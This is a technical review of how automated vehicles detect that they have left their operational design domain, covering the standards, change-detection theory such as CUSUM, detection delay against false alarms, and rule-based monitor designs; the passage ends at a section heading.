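# Detecting when an automated vehicle has left its operational design domain, and what it should do then

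## What an operational design domain is and what it means to leave it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a supervising driver. It steers, brakes, signals, monitors the road and plans manoeuvres, while a person or a fleet operator still chooses the destination. Manufacturers design nearly every ADS for certain conditions only, which make up its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, gives the example of a driverless lorry that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre thirty miles away. Its ODD is the port and the roads of that one route, in daytime. If the lorry is still on the road at nightfall, it has left its ODD because the conditions have changed, even though the lorry has not.

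J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver supervises throughout and can deal with whatever the system cannot handle. A Level 5 system has no ODD to leave, since by definition it can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could. Leaving the ODD is therefore a concern at Levels 3 and 4, where the ADS does all the driving but only inside its ODD.

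The manufacturer chooses both the level and the ODD. A level describes how the designers intend to divide the work between person and machine, and SAE International holds that no set of outside tests could establish it. An ODD's limits usually reflect what the technology can do, but they may also reflect revenue or how much risk the company will accept.

### Who acts when the ODD ends

At Level 3, a person called the fallback-ready user must respond to a takeover request. This user usually sits in the driver's seat and need not watch the road. The ADS has to detect that it is about to exceed its limits, issue the request in time, and keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. The user then either drives on or brings the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

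If the person does nothing, the vehicle may be able to stop itself in its lane as a last resort. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and counts it as a function of the vehicle, separate from the ADS. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder, but they are not Level 4 because they are not guaranteed to do so everywhere.

At Level 4, nobody in the vehicle has to respond. The ADS must reach the minimal-risk condition by a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which can range from stopping in the lane to driving back to a depot. If the passenger of a Level 4 motorway system is asleep when the motorway ends, the system may sound an alert, because the passenger will have to drive if the trip is to continue. If the passenger sleeps on, the vehicle stops safely without help. A Level 3 system must therefore warn early enough for a person to look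 up, understand the road and take the wheel, while a Level 4 system needs only enough time for its own manoeuvre.

### Writing an ODD down

The international standard for describing an ODD is ISO 34503, published as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). It sorts operating conditions into scenery (roads, junctions and other fixed features), environmental conditions (weather, light, airborne particles, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). Each category contains attributes, and an ODD lists these attributes with the values that the manufacturer permits. An ODD for a simple motorway system might have four lines (the numbers are invented for illustration).

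| Attribute | Heading in ISO 34503 | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Scenery: drivable area type | Motorway |
| Speed | Dynamic elements: subject vehicle | Up to 60 km/h |
| Rain | Environmental conditions: rainfall | Up to 2 mm per hour |
| Daylight | Environmental conditions: illumination | Day |

All four conditions must hold at once. The ADS can keep the vehicle under 60 km/h, but it can't control the other conditions, such as rain.

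ISO calls for an objective boundary, but real descriptions are often looser than the table. *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* (Shakeri, 2024) summarises the conditions for Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, as they then stood. Drivers could activate it only on German motorways in heavy traffic, with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels, at up to 60 km/h. Heavy rain, heavy fog, snowstorms and construction sites were among the conditions that triggered a takeover request. A computer can check the 60 km/h limit directly, but it can check for "heavy rain" only after an engineer sets a numerical threshold. The standards body ASAM (2025) has since released OpenODD, a machine-readable format for such specifications.

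ISO distinguishes the ODD, the conditions a vehicle is designed to handle, from the target operational domain, the conditions it can expect to meet where its operator deploys it. If the target operational domain includes conditions outside the ODD, the vehicle will sooner or later leave its ODD. According to the standard, no practical ODD definition will cover every occurrence, so it calls for fallback manoeuvres in the design from the start.

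### The formal version, and the gap between measured and true

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, turns such a list into mathematics. Each attribute is a variable with a set of possible values, and the operational domain is every combination of those values. With three road types (motorway, regional, rural) and two times of day there are six combinations. A specification is a set of statements joined by "and", and the ODD is the subset of combinations that make the whole specification true. For the motorway system above:

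Spec = (road = motorway) ∧ (speed ≤ 60 km/h) ∧ (rain ≤ 2 mm/h) ∧ (light = day)

The current operational domain, or COD, is the list of values here and now. ODD monitoring consists in checking whether the COD satisfies the specification:

COD ∈ ODD ⟺ Spec(COD) = true

A COD of (motorway, 55 km/h, 0.5 mm/h, day) passes. Changing the rain to 3 mm/h makes the third statement false, and so the whole specification is false, whatever the other values are. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 34503 uses the term "ODD border" without directly defining it. The paper takes the term to mean the attribute, or combination of attributes, that sets the limit at which the vehicle must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre or a handover to the fallback-ready user.

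Writing the rule as a formula also makes small errors easier to notice. Shakeri's worked example permits driving "up to" 60 km/h in words but "less than" 60 km/h in symbols, so a vehicle travelling at exactly 60 km/h is inside the domain according to the words and outside it according to the formula.

A more important difference is what "current" means. For ISO, the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle. For Shakeri, it is the set of values that the vehicle's sensors have measured. A runtime monitor, which does the checking during the drive, can use only the measured values. Suppose the true rainfall is 2.4 mm/h, above the ODD's limit, and the sensor reports 1.8, below it. The vehicle has left its ODD, but the monitor raises no alarm. If this continues until it is too late to act, the result is a missed exit. If the two numbers were swapped, the monitor would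 raise a false alarm in permitted weather. In both cases the monitor applies the rule correctly, but the measurement is wrong.

Some attributes never reach the monitor. Shakeri's example is a vehicle with no detector for smoke. The specification may also omit a condition, and one then has to decide what the omission means. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an omitted attribute may take any value. The four-line motorway specification would then allow driving in dense fog and through roadworks, which its writer surely did not intend. It needs at least two more lines, one setting a minimum visibility, say 150 metres, and one excluding roadworks.

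### How much warning an exit gives

An ODD exit occurs when actual conditions stop satisfying the ODD, whether or not the vehicle detects it. How hard an exit is to detect depends a good deal on how it happens.

An ADS can foresee some exits from a map. If the motorway ends in two kilometres, a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h will reach the end in two minutes, and the ADS can issue its takeover request while all the domain's conditions are still met. This requires an up-to-date map and the vehicle's correct position on it. The ADS can similarly use a clock to anticipate sunset if its domain is limited to daylight.

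Other exits are gradual. For example, fog may thicken over ten minutes, reducing visibility from 400 metres to 100. This gives plenty of warning that an exit is coming, but the exact moment is hard to pinpoint. With visibility falling by 30 metres a minute, a constant measurement error of 15 metres makes the alarm half a minute early or late.

Exits can also be sudden, such as when a vehicle meets an unannounced, unmapped lane closure. If the sensors detect the first cones at 100 metres, a vehicle at 60 km/h reaches them in six seconds. A Level 3 system that keeps driving for "several seconds" after its takeover request could take all of that time. ISO defines the current operational domain as conditions in the vehicle's "immediate vicinity" but gives no distance, so whoever writes the specification must decide whether the exit occurs when the cones come within sensor range or when the vehicle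 reaches them.

The same cones may not take another vehicle outside its ODD. One of SAE International's sample ODDs excludes roads under construction. In another J3016 example, a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks *within* its ODD, cannot get past them, and requests remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the ADS but the ADS still does the driving. The human supplies a new path and the vehicle continues.

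Brettin and colleagues question whether an ADS that needs remote human help to get through roadworks was inside its ODD in the first place. If it was outside, and the connection to the remote human fails halfway, the vehicle may have no onboard system fit to bring it to a safe stop. They doubt that a yes-or-no ODD is adequate for vehicles that use remote help. On a vehicle without remote help, the monitor must still decide whether the vehicle is inside its ODD or not.

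### Exits, faults and unfamiliar input

A vehicle leaves its ODD when its surroundings no longer meet the specification, whereas a fault is a problem in the vehicle itself. SAE International defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. An exit or a fault can happen without the other. If a radar sensor fails on a dry motorway at noon, a Level 3 system must issue a takeover request even though the vehicle is still within its ODD. A Level 3 system built for traffic jams leaves its ODD when the jam clears, even though every part of it works and free-flowing motorway traffic is among the most ordinary scenes in any collection of driving data.

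That last point also distinguishes exits from out-of-distribution inputs. Many driving systems recognise objects with learned components, which engineers train on large sets of recorded examples, and an out-of-distribution input is sensor data unlike those examples. For example, a lorry ahead might carry a polished steel tank that mirrors the traffic behind it. The vehicle is on a motorway in dry weather and daylight, and nothing has broken, yet the training data may have included nothing like that image. J3016 does not discuss such inputs by name. Its closest example is a Level 4 vehicle that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, until a remote assistant looks through the cameras and identifies it as an empty bag.

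These differences limit what any one monitor can detect. A check of the written conditions will not flag the broken radar or the mirrored tank. A detector of unfamiliar images may raise no alarm at nightfall if the training data included plenty of night driving and the manufacturer restricted the system to daytime for some other reason. The three situations can also occur together or look alike. Dirt on a lens, for example, may blur an image much as fog does, so a fault can be mistaken for an exit from the domain.

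### When a brief change does not count

SAE International notes that transient changes in road conditions "do not necessarily represent an 'ODD exit'", since the ADS determines when a change calls for fallback. Without this note, a strict reading of the formula would count fifty metres of faded lane markings as an exit followed by a return. In the accompanying example, a Level 3 motorway system that requires clearly visible lane lines crosses a short stretch of obscured markings by using other information, such as a digital map or the path of the vehicle ahead. When the lines later disappear for longer, the system issues a takeover request.

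The remark is sensible engineering, but it makes a monitor hard to test. If an exit happens only when the ADS determines that it has happened, the ADS can never be late in detecting one and can never miss one. The remark is also hard to reconcile with another note in the same document, according to which Level 3 and 4 systems are designed to prevent operation outside their ODD. The tolerance would be better placed in the specification itself, which could require visible lane lines with gaps of no more than, say, three seconds. The exit would then occur at a definite time, when the gap passes three seconds, and an outside observer could establish it without relying on the vehicle's own determination. Shakeri's grammar cannot yet express such time limits, which Shakeri leaves to future work.

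### From exit to stop

If the exit has a definite time, the events that follow can be timed from it. The exit occurs when actual conditions no longer satisfy the specification. Detection occurs when the monitor raises its alarm, and the time between the two is the detection delay. The decision follows, when the ADS chooses whether to request a takeover, ask for remote assistance, continue with restrictions, or stop. The response begins when the person takes the wheel or the vehicle starts its manoeuvre, and the stop occurs when the vehicle reaches a minimal-risk condition.

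Real cases do not always go through all five. A driver who takes over may simply drive on, and a remote assistant may get the vehicle moving again. If the map shows an exit in advance, detection and even the response can come before it. Both come after a sudden exit, and at 60 km/h every second of delay takes the vehicle almost 17 metres further into conditions it was not designed for.

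## Theory: the trade-off between late detection and false alarms

The mathematical theory that quantifies the trade-off between late detection and false alarms grew out of factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. An inspector wanted to know at once that a machine had drifted out of adjustment, without halting the line for every odd part. A runtime monitor in an automated vehicle faces the same problem. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes how trying to detect a change quickly makes a detector "trigger-happy", while trying too hard to avoid false alarms causes long delays.

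### Judging one frame at a time

Suppose a monitor scores each camera frame for how foggy the scene looks and raises an alarm whenever the score passes a threshold. The camera takes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. If only 0.1% of frames in permitted weather pass the threshold, the monitor still raises 36 false alarms an hour. Passengers would not tolerate that many, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of these frames correctly.

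The monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarming frames in a row. If frames err independently, three consecutive errors have a probability of one in a billion, and the monitor raises one false alarm in about 28,000 hours. Waiting also delays detection, especially in thin fog. If 60% of frames in fog exceed the threshold, the first does so after 1.7 frames on average, and a run of three is complete after nine, or just under a second. If only 30% exceed it, the run takes about 5 seconds, and at 10% it takes nearly two minutes.

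But frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so their errors are correlated. If low sun causes an error in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. Suppose that 0.1% of ordinary frames pass the threshold, but each has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 36 bad frames an hour then come in three or four bursts averaging ten frames each, and 81% of bursts reach a third frame. Requiring three consecutive frames now gives nearly three false alarms an hour, compared with one in 28,000 hours if errors were independent. Reducing the rate to one per 100 hours would require 57 consecutive frames, or almost six seconds.

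### Adding up the evidence

Counting runs also wastes information. A frame barely over the threshold counts as much as one far over it, and a single frame just under it resets the count to zero. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a better procedure, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which weighs every frame and keeps a running total.

The weight comes from two probability distributions. Call f₀ the distribution of scores inside the ODD and f₁ the distribution outside it. For a score x, the log-likelihood ratio is

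ℓ(x) = ln [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ]

It is positive when the score is more typical of fog and negative when it is more typical of clear weather. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in clear weather and on 1 in fog. The formula then simplifies to ℓ(x) = x − 0.5. The monitor updates its total W with each frame and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h:

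W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + ℓ(x_t)), alarm when W_t ≥ h

Subtracting 0.5 from five scores of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 gives contributions of −0.3, −0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.1. The running total starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so it stays at 0 for two frames and then climbs to 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. Without this floor, an hour of clear weather would build up a large negative total, which high scores in fog would have to cancel before any alarm could sound.

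How fast the total climbs after an exit depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, written D. This is the average of ℓ(x) when the scores really do come from f₁:

D = ∫ f₁(x) ln [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ] dx

D measures how much evidence one frame supplies, on average, that conditions have changed. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. If fog and clear weather produced identical scores, D would be zero and no monitor could tell them apart. In the bell-curve example, D is half the square of the shift, or 0.5. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the average of ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it. The total therefore stays near zero inside the ODD. Once the vehicle leaves, the total rises by about D per frame and reaches h after roughly h/D frames.

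For independent samples, CUSUM's mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h. If ℓ is summed from some frame inside the ODD and never reset, the likelihood ratio that the sum represents has a mean of exactly 1, so the chance that it ever reaches e^h is at most 1 in e^h. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new sum at every frame and raising an alarm when any of them reaches h. Lorden (1971) proved in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* that if each sum has at most a chance α of ever giving a false alarm, the combined procedure runs for at least 1/α samples on average before its first one. Here α is 1/e^h, which gives the bound.

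### What a quieter monitor costs

If a manufacturer will accept one false alarm per 100 hours, then at 10 frames a second that is one per 3.6 million frames. The threshold is the natural logarithm of 3.6 million, about 15.1. With D = 0.5, the delay is about 30 frames, or 3 seconds. With D = 0.05, a shift of about a third of a standard deviation in the bell-curve example, the delay is about 30 seconds.

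| Mean time between false alarms, at least | Threshold h | Delay if D = 0.5 | Delay if D = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10.5 | 2.1 s | 21 s |
| 100 hours | 15.1 | 3.0 s | 30 s |
| 10,000 hours | 19.7 | 3.9 s | 39 s |

Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval, a monitor can become ten thousand times quieter without even doubling its delay. Speed is expensive for the same reason. Halving the 3-second delay means halving h, and the guaranteed interval between false alarms then falls from 100 hours to just over three minutes. (The guarantee is conservative, and the true interval would be several times longer, but nobody would want that monitor either.)

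A single-frame threshold is far slower in the same example. To give only one false alarm per 100 hours, it would have to be about five standard deviations above the clear-weather average. Scores in fog would exceed it so rarely that the average delay would be nearly an hour, compared with 3 seconds for CUSUM. Xie and colleagues attribute this weakness to "information loss", since the single-frame rule ignores all earlier frames.

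Their own illustration uses a much smaller change, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at sample 500, which is too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised its alarm 60 samples after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it caused a false alarm at sample 112. The 60-sample delay comes from a single simulated run and was lucky, because the average delay for a shift this small is several times longer.

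No algorithm can avoid the trade-off between detection delay and false alarms. Lorden showed that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay in the limit of very rare false alarms, and Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the result holds exactly, not only in the limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the bound to detecting when a language model starts to make things up. It explains that a detector whose false alarms are γ samples apart must collect ln γ nats of evidence before it stops, and that each sample supplies D nats.

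Once a manufacturer has fixed the false-alarm rate and the frame rate, it can detect an exit sooner only by raising D, usually with better sensors or a better score. Contributions to D from independent sources add together. If a camera supplies 0.05 nats per frame and a separate visibility sensor supplies 0.45, together they supply 0.5, and the 30-second delay shrinks to 3 seconds.

Correlation weakens CUSUM too. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that T. L. Lai extended Lorden's bound to dependent data in 1998, replacing D with the evidence that each new sample adds to the earlier ones. If the noise in neighbouring frames has a correlation of 0.9, each new frame in the bell-curve example adds about a nineteenth as much evidence as an independent one would, and the 3-second delay grows to nearly a minute. If an engineer overlooks the correlation and keeps the simple formula, the monitor counts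 one long stretch of glare as many separate pieces of evidence and raises false alarms within minutes.

### From hours to trips

Passengers experience false alarms trip by trip, so it is useful to convert the mean time between false alarms into a probability per trip. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that, for procedures of this kind, the time to a false alarm follows roughly an exponential distribution. A monitor that averages 100 hours between false alarms therefore has about a 0.5% chance of raising one on a half-hour trip. A 2% chance per half-hour trip corresponds to a mean of about 25 hours, a threshold of 13.7 and, with D = 0.5, a delay of 2.7 seconds.

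*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) uses such a probability directly. It gives a lower bound on the time a detector needs to raise an alarm in, say, 95% of cases while keeping the chance of a false alarm over the whole period below a set level. For the half-hour trip, with a 2% chance of a false alarm and the bell-curve scores, the bound is about 1.4 seconds. Detectors may not be able to reach this bound, but it rules out a monitor that achieves the same reliability in half a second.

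Whether a 2% chance of a false alarm per trip is tolerable depends on how often real exits happen. Suppose that 1 trip in 200 includes an exit and that the monitor detects 95% of exits in time. In 10,000 trips, 50 include an exit, and the monitor catches 47 or 48 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 2% of the other 9,950 trips, or 199 trips. Only about 19% of its alarms are real, so a fallback-ready user would take the wheel needlessly about four times for every genuine exit.

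Catching every exit would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 20%. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help more. To make half the alarms real, the manufacturer would have to cut that rate from 2% of trips to about 0.5%, which by the CUSUM formula adds 0.3 seconds of delay if D = 0.5 and about 3 seconds if D = 0.05. If exits became ten times rarer, perhaps because the operator stopped sending vehicles out in doubtful weather, the share of real alarms at the original settings would drop to about 2%, although the monitor would be no worse.

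### Setting the threshold from costs

Four false alarms for every real one may still be a good bargain. Let p be the probability, given everything the monitor has measured, that the vehicle is outside its ODD now. Let F be the cost of a needless stop and M the cost of a missed exit. Stopping costs (1 − p)F on average and driving on costs pM, so the vehicle should stop when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed exit is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should stop once p passes 1/51, or about 2%. Most stops at that threshold will be needless, which is right because a missed exit is so much worse. The monitor with 199 false alarms and 47.5 real ones is better than no monitor as long as a missed exit is more than about four times as bad as a needless stop.

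F, the harm done by a false alarm, is hard to estimate because it depends on where the vehicle is and how it responds. A needless stop in a car park wastes a few minutes, but one in the lane of a fast motorway can cause a crash. If slowing down needlessly does a tenth as much harm as stopping needlessly, and slowing down offers much the same protection, then it is justified at a much lower p. This is a reason to give a monitor more than one alarm level.

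The formula assumes that the monitor must decide on the current frame, but it could wait a tenth of a second for another. The mathematician A. N. Shiryaev solved the version in which the monitor may wait, and *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) sets out the solution. This version assigns a penalty to each sample of delay and a larger penalty to a false alarm. The best rule is again to raise an alarm when p reaches a fixed threshold, though finding that threshold requires numerical computation. The monitor updates p with each frame by Bayes' rule. In the bell-curve example, a score of 1.3 raises p from 2% to about 4.3%.

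This version can also use prior knowledge. If ρ is the chance that the exit occurs at the next frame, given that it has not yet occurred, the delay is roughly

|ln α| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|)

where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. On an ordinary stretch of motorway ρ is practically zero and contributes nothing. Where a map or a roadside transmitter reports roadworks just ahead, ρ might be 0.05 per frame. It then contributes as much as a weak sensor with D = 0.05 and cuts that sensor's delay in half.

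*Quickest Change Detection* checks a refined version of this formula against simulation, using bell-curve scores like those above and ρ = 0.01. At a false-alarm probability of 12%, the simulated delay averaged 6.9 samples and the formula gave 10.3. At 0.00056%, the simulated delay averaged 27.6 samples and the formula gave 30.2. The formula therefore overestimates the delay for a monitor that raises many false alarms but is fairly accurate for one that raises few. The simulation also supports the logarithmic relationship between delay and false-alarm probability, since making false alarms about 20,000 times less likely only quadrupled the delay.

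### The distance budget

Whether 3 seconds is fast enough depends on what has to happen next. Suppose the monitor needs a time t_detect to raise its alarm, the vehicle then waits t_handover for a person who never responds, and finally it brakes to a stop at a deceleration a. From speed v it covers

d = v (t_detect + t_handover) + v² / 2a

A vehicle travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) that needs 3 seconds for detection and 10 seconds for the handover covers 469 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres, for a total of 632 metres. The handover time and the deceleration are figures from UN regulations.

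| Case | Detection | Handover | Distance to a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 3 s | 10 s | 251 m |
| 130 km/h | 3 s | 10 s | 632 m |
| 130 km/h, weak evidence (D = 0.05) | 30 s | 10 s | 1,607 m |
| 130 km/h, no handover (Level 4) | 3 s | none | 271 m |

For an exit at a fixed place, such as a closed lane, the vehicle must complete detection, handover and braking between the point where its sensors first pick up the closure and the closure itself. Suppose they pick it up at 250 metres. Braking from 130 km/h takes 163 metres, and the vehicle covers the other 87 in 2.4 seconds, which is less than the 3 seconds needed for detection alone. With that sensor range, the full sequence fits only at about 60 km/h or below. Removing the handover nearly solves the problem, as the last line of the table shows, but requires a Level 4 vehicle.

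Weather is different because there may be no fixed boundary for the vehicle to stop before. If a cloudburst begins overhead, the vehicle drives those 632 metres in conditions it was not designed for. Some of that driving may be harmless, and the manufacturer can also leave a margin by setting the ODD's rain limit below the point where the sensors begin to fail.

### Forecasting the exit

Longer-range sensors would help, but a fast Level 3 vehicle often has to give the warning before anything is visible. A map can warn of the end of a motorway. For conditions that vary, *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) proposes forecasting the ODD's variables a few steps ahead and raising an alarm based on the forecast.

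Their simplest forecasting model treats each reading of a quantity such as visibility as a true value, which changes by a random amount at each step, plus measurement noise. The ADS uses the readings so far to compute a probability distribution for the reading k steps ahead (for example, ten steps of half a second). It then calculates the probability that this reading will fall outside the ODD. The ADS issues a standard warning that the vehicle is reaching its limits if the probability exceeds a lower threshold, and a critical warning that the vehicle is about to leave the ODD if it exceeds a higher one.

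Suppose the ODD requires 150 metres of visibility and the current estimate is 190 metres, with a standard error of 5 metres. True visibility varies by about 6 metres per step, and the sensor's noise is 10 metres. The forecast for ten steps ahead is still centred on 190 metres, but its standard deviation has grown to 22 metres, which gives a 3.5% probability of visibility below the limit. If the ADS issues a standard warning above 5% and a critical warning above 20%, it issues neither here. At an estimate of 175 metres the probability is 13%, so it issues a standard warning. At 165 metres the probability is 25%, so it issues a critical warning.

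After a critical warning, the ADS makes a second calculation, comparing the expected benefit of continuing under automation with that of handing over to the driver. This calculation includes a camera-based estimate of whether the driver is attentive. If handing over scores better, the ADS issues a takeover request. If automation scores better, the vehicle enters an emergency mode and stops, because it is about to leave its ODD.

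A five-second forecast is too short for a 10-second handover. Ríos Insua and colleagues require the forecast to cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a buffer, which here would mean 20 steps or more. In the visibility example, a 20-step forecast from 190 metres has a standard deviation of 29 metres and puts 8% of the probability below the limit. This triggers a warning, whereas the five-second forecast from the same reading did not. Forecasting thus gives earlier warnings but causes more false alarms, just as lowering h does.

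The researchers tested a simplified version on a simulated road of 1,000 cells, each clear or containing a rock or a puddle, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The automation could sense rocks three cells ahead and puddles only one cell ahead, so it had to forecast the rest. Every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control after a takeover request. When they raised the thresholds for road alarms and made the system quicker to take control back from a distracted driver, crashes and skids fell substantially.

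Ríos Insua and colleagues conclude that human error caused the crashes, but their assumptions made this conclusion almost inevitable. The automation always saw a rock three cells away, moved at most three cells per step and could stop at once, so it could not hit one. A distracted driver saw two cells ahead, could move four per step and reacted a step late. The more useful lesson is that an early alarm does harm if it hands control to someone who is not ready. They set all the thresholds by hand and leave optimising them to later work.

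### When lateness hardly matters

One model appears to contradict the emphasis on fast detection. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, estimated how failures in an automated vehicle add up to accidents over 9,100 hours of driving, about a year of continuous driving. Their simulated vehicle moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is at a junction, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They took the transition rates from recordings of human drivers. The vehicle may detect a hazard at once, or overlook it and detect it late. When it overlooks a hazard, the average delay is 0.8 seconds in fast driving away from junctions and up to about 3 seconds in slow driving at junctions.

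Popov and colleagues found that the length of the lapse had a negligible effect compared with the failure rate of the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond to what the sensors detect. The probability of overlooking a hazard did matter. With a perfect driving policy, the chance of a serious accident over the 9,100 hours was about 0.1% when the vehicle overlooked one hazard in a thousand, and about 0.01% when it overlooked one in ten thousand.

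The finding about lateness rests on assumed numbers. In most of the experiments, no accident could happen during a lapse. In the set devoted to late detection, the accident rate during a lapse was 10⁻⁵. If that is per hour, like the model's other rates, the chance of an accident in a 0.8-second lapse is about two in a billion, and doubling the lapse could not make a visible difference. That set also kept the average lapse lengths fixed and varied the failure rates.

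The hazards in the model also differ from an ODD exit. A car braking ahead is an ordinary event inside the ODD and may be over in seconds, whereas an ODD exit can last for the rest of the trip, with the driving policy working throughout in conditions its designers excluded. The policy's failure rate dominates the model's results, which is some reason to expect that time spent outside the ODD would have a large effect, though Popov and colleagues did not simulate it.

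### Where the distributions come from

Calculating a delay from D requires knowing f₀ and f₁, which the theory does not provide. A wrong f₁ can disable the monitor. For example, the CUSUM built for fog that shifts the score by one standard deviation works poorly in thinner fog that shifts it by only a third of one. Each frame adds x − 0.5 to the total, and x averages only 0.32, so the total keeps falling back towards zero even though the vehicle has left its ODD. It reaches the threshold only by chance, after about ten minutes on average, whereas a monitor designed for the thin fog would need about 30 seconds. Thickening fog passes through such intermediate stages, but the standard theory assumes one abrupt change from f₀ to f₁.

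Engineers can estimate f₀ and check the false-alarm rate using ordinary driving. If a monitor runs for 300 representative hours inside the ODD without a false alarm, they can be 95% confident that it gives fewer than one per 100 hours. Checking the detection rate is harder because it requires recorded exits. To be 95% confident that a monitor detects at least 95% of exits in time, engineers need 59 exits with no misses. At one exit per 200 trips, that takes nearly 12,000 trips. If all 59 exits were due to fog, the result would not show how well the monitor detects roadworks.

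## Design studies: monitors that check written conditions

The simplest kind of runtime monitor compares current conditions with the written ODD, one condition at a time, and raises an alarm when any condition is not met. An engineer can read its rules and see why an alarm went off. Most of the evidence about such monitors comes from designs, prototypes and simulations, which are more useful for learning how to build one than for judging how well it works on the road.

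### From a written list to a decision

The first step is to put the ODD into a form that software can check. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) does this with Pkl, a configuration language that Apple developed. The paper's template follows the headings of ISO 34503. A manufacturer fills it in, and the software checks the type and range of each entry. In the example, the template caps the speed limit at 30, so an entry of 31 produces an error message that points to the faulty line. Some entries, such as the side of the road traffic drives on, have no default value, so nobody can leave them out by accident.

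All of this happens before any vehicle moves. Skoglund and colleagues have yet to develop the further logic needed to check live conditions against the finished document. The range check also depends on well-chosen ranges. Their template accepts lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 metres, so it would reject the sample ODD in *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023), which requires lanes at least 3.7 metres wide.

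That sample, from a project for the Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR), makes what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, that a vehicle may drive in any condition the ODD does not exclude. It excludes light, medium and heavy rain but only heavy snow, so a vehicle that followed it would have to stop for a drizzle but could drive through light snow. Skoglund and colleagues chose a restrictive format, which allows only what the ODD lists. If the writer forgets a condition, the vehicle stays parked when it could have driven, which is safer than driving when it should not.

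The second step is to find the current value of each condition. Suppose a motorway system has the five conditions below (the values are invented).

| Condition | Source | Latest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road is a motorway | Map and satellite position | Motorway | True |
| Speed up to 60 km/h | Wheel sensors | 55 km/h | True |
| Rain up to 2 mm/h | Rain sensor on the windscreen | 0.5 mm/h | True |
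| Daylight | Clock and light sensor | Day | True |
| Visibility at least 150 m | Roadside weather station | 400 m, three minutes ago | Unknown |

Vehicle diagnostics determine whether a reading is used. If a self-test finds that the rain sensor has failed, the third result becomes "unknown" too, even if the sensor is still sending a plausible number.

The third step combines the results. One false condition still puts the vehicle outside its ODD. If none is false but at least one is unknown, the answer is unknown.

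Vreeswijk and colleagues take a missing value to mean that the ADS cannot operate safely and so must not operate. This is prudent, but stopping at every gap in the data can make a vehicle almost unusable. Earlier work in the same project gave 40 attributes the highest priority. If a monitor needed all 40, each were available 99.9% of the time, and gaps occurred independently, at least one would be missing about 4% of the time.

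A designer can soften the rule by giving each reading an expiry time and, where possible, a second source. Vreeswijk and colleagues want updates to arrive faster than the attribute changes significantly, which for visibility means within about a minute, so the three-minute-old reading in the table has expired. Before treating the lack of a current reading as an exit, the monitor could switch to a camera-based estimate, or the vehicle could slow down while it waits for the next message.

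### Margins and hysteresis

A monitor that raises its alarm exactly at the ODD's limit leaves no time to respond. Vreeswijk and colleagues say that prudent developers add a tolerance margin so that the vehicle can act before it loses the ability to drive safely. For the 150-metre visibility limit, if the measurement can be 15 metres too high and fog can cut visibility by 30 metres a minute, an alarm at 180 metres allows for the error and still leaves half a minute to respond.

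The margin causes alarms between 150 and 180 metres that are, strictly speaking, false, because the vehicle is still inside its ODD. Many of them will come in fog that never gets thicker.

Readings that hover around the threshold cause a different problem. Suppose visibility goes from 200 metres to 175, 185, 178, 210 and then 225. With a single threshold at 180, the monitor raises and cancels an alarm twice. Engineers avoid this with hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for leaving and re-entering. If the vehicle leaves below 180 metres and may return only above 220, the same readings produce one alarm, which lasts until the final reading. The driver takes over only once, but has to keep driving at 210 metres, when the system could have driven.

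Time limits can keep a monitor from treating a very short change, such as a brief stretch of faded lane markings, as an exit from the ODD. Vreeswijk and colleagues propose adding a duration to the ODD for each attribute that could cause an unplanned exit. A condition might be "visibility below 150 metres for more than five seconds". A vehicle at 130 km/h travels 181 metres in five seconds, so a duration that suits a traffic-jam system may be far too long for one that drives at high speed.

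### Shrinking the domain after a fault

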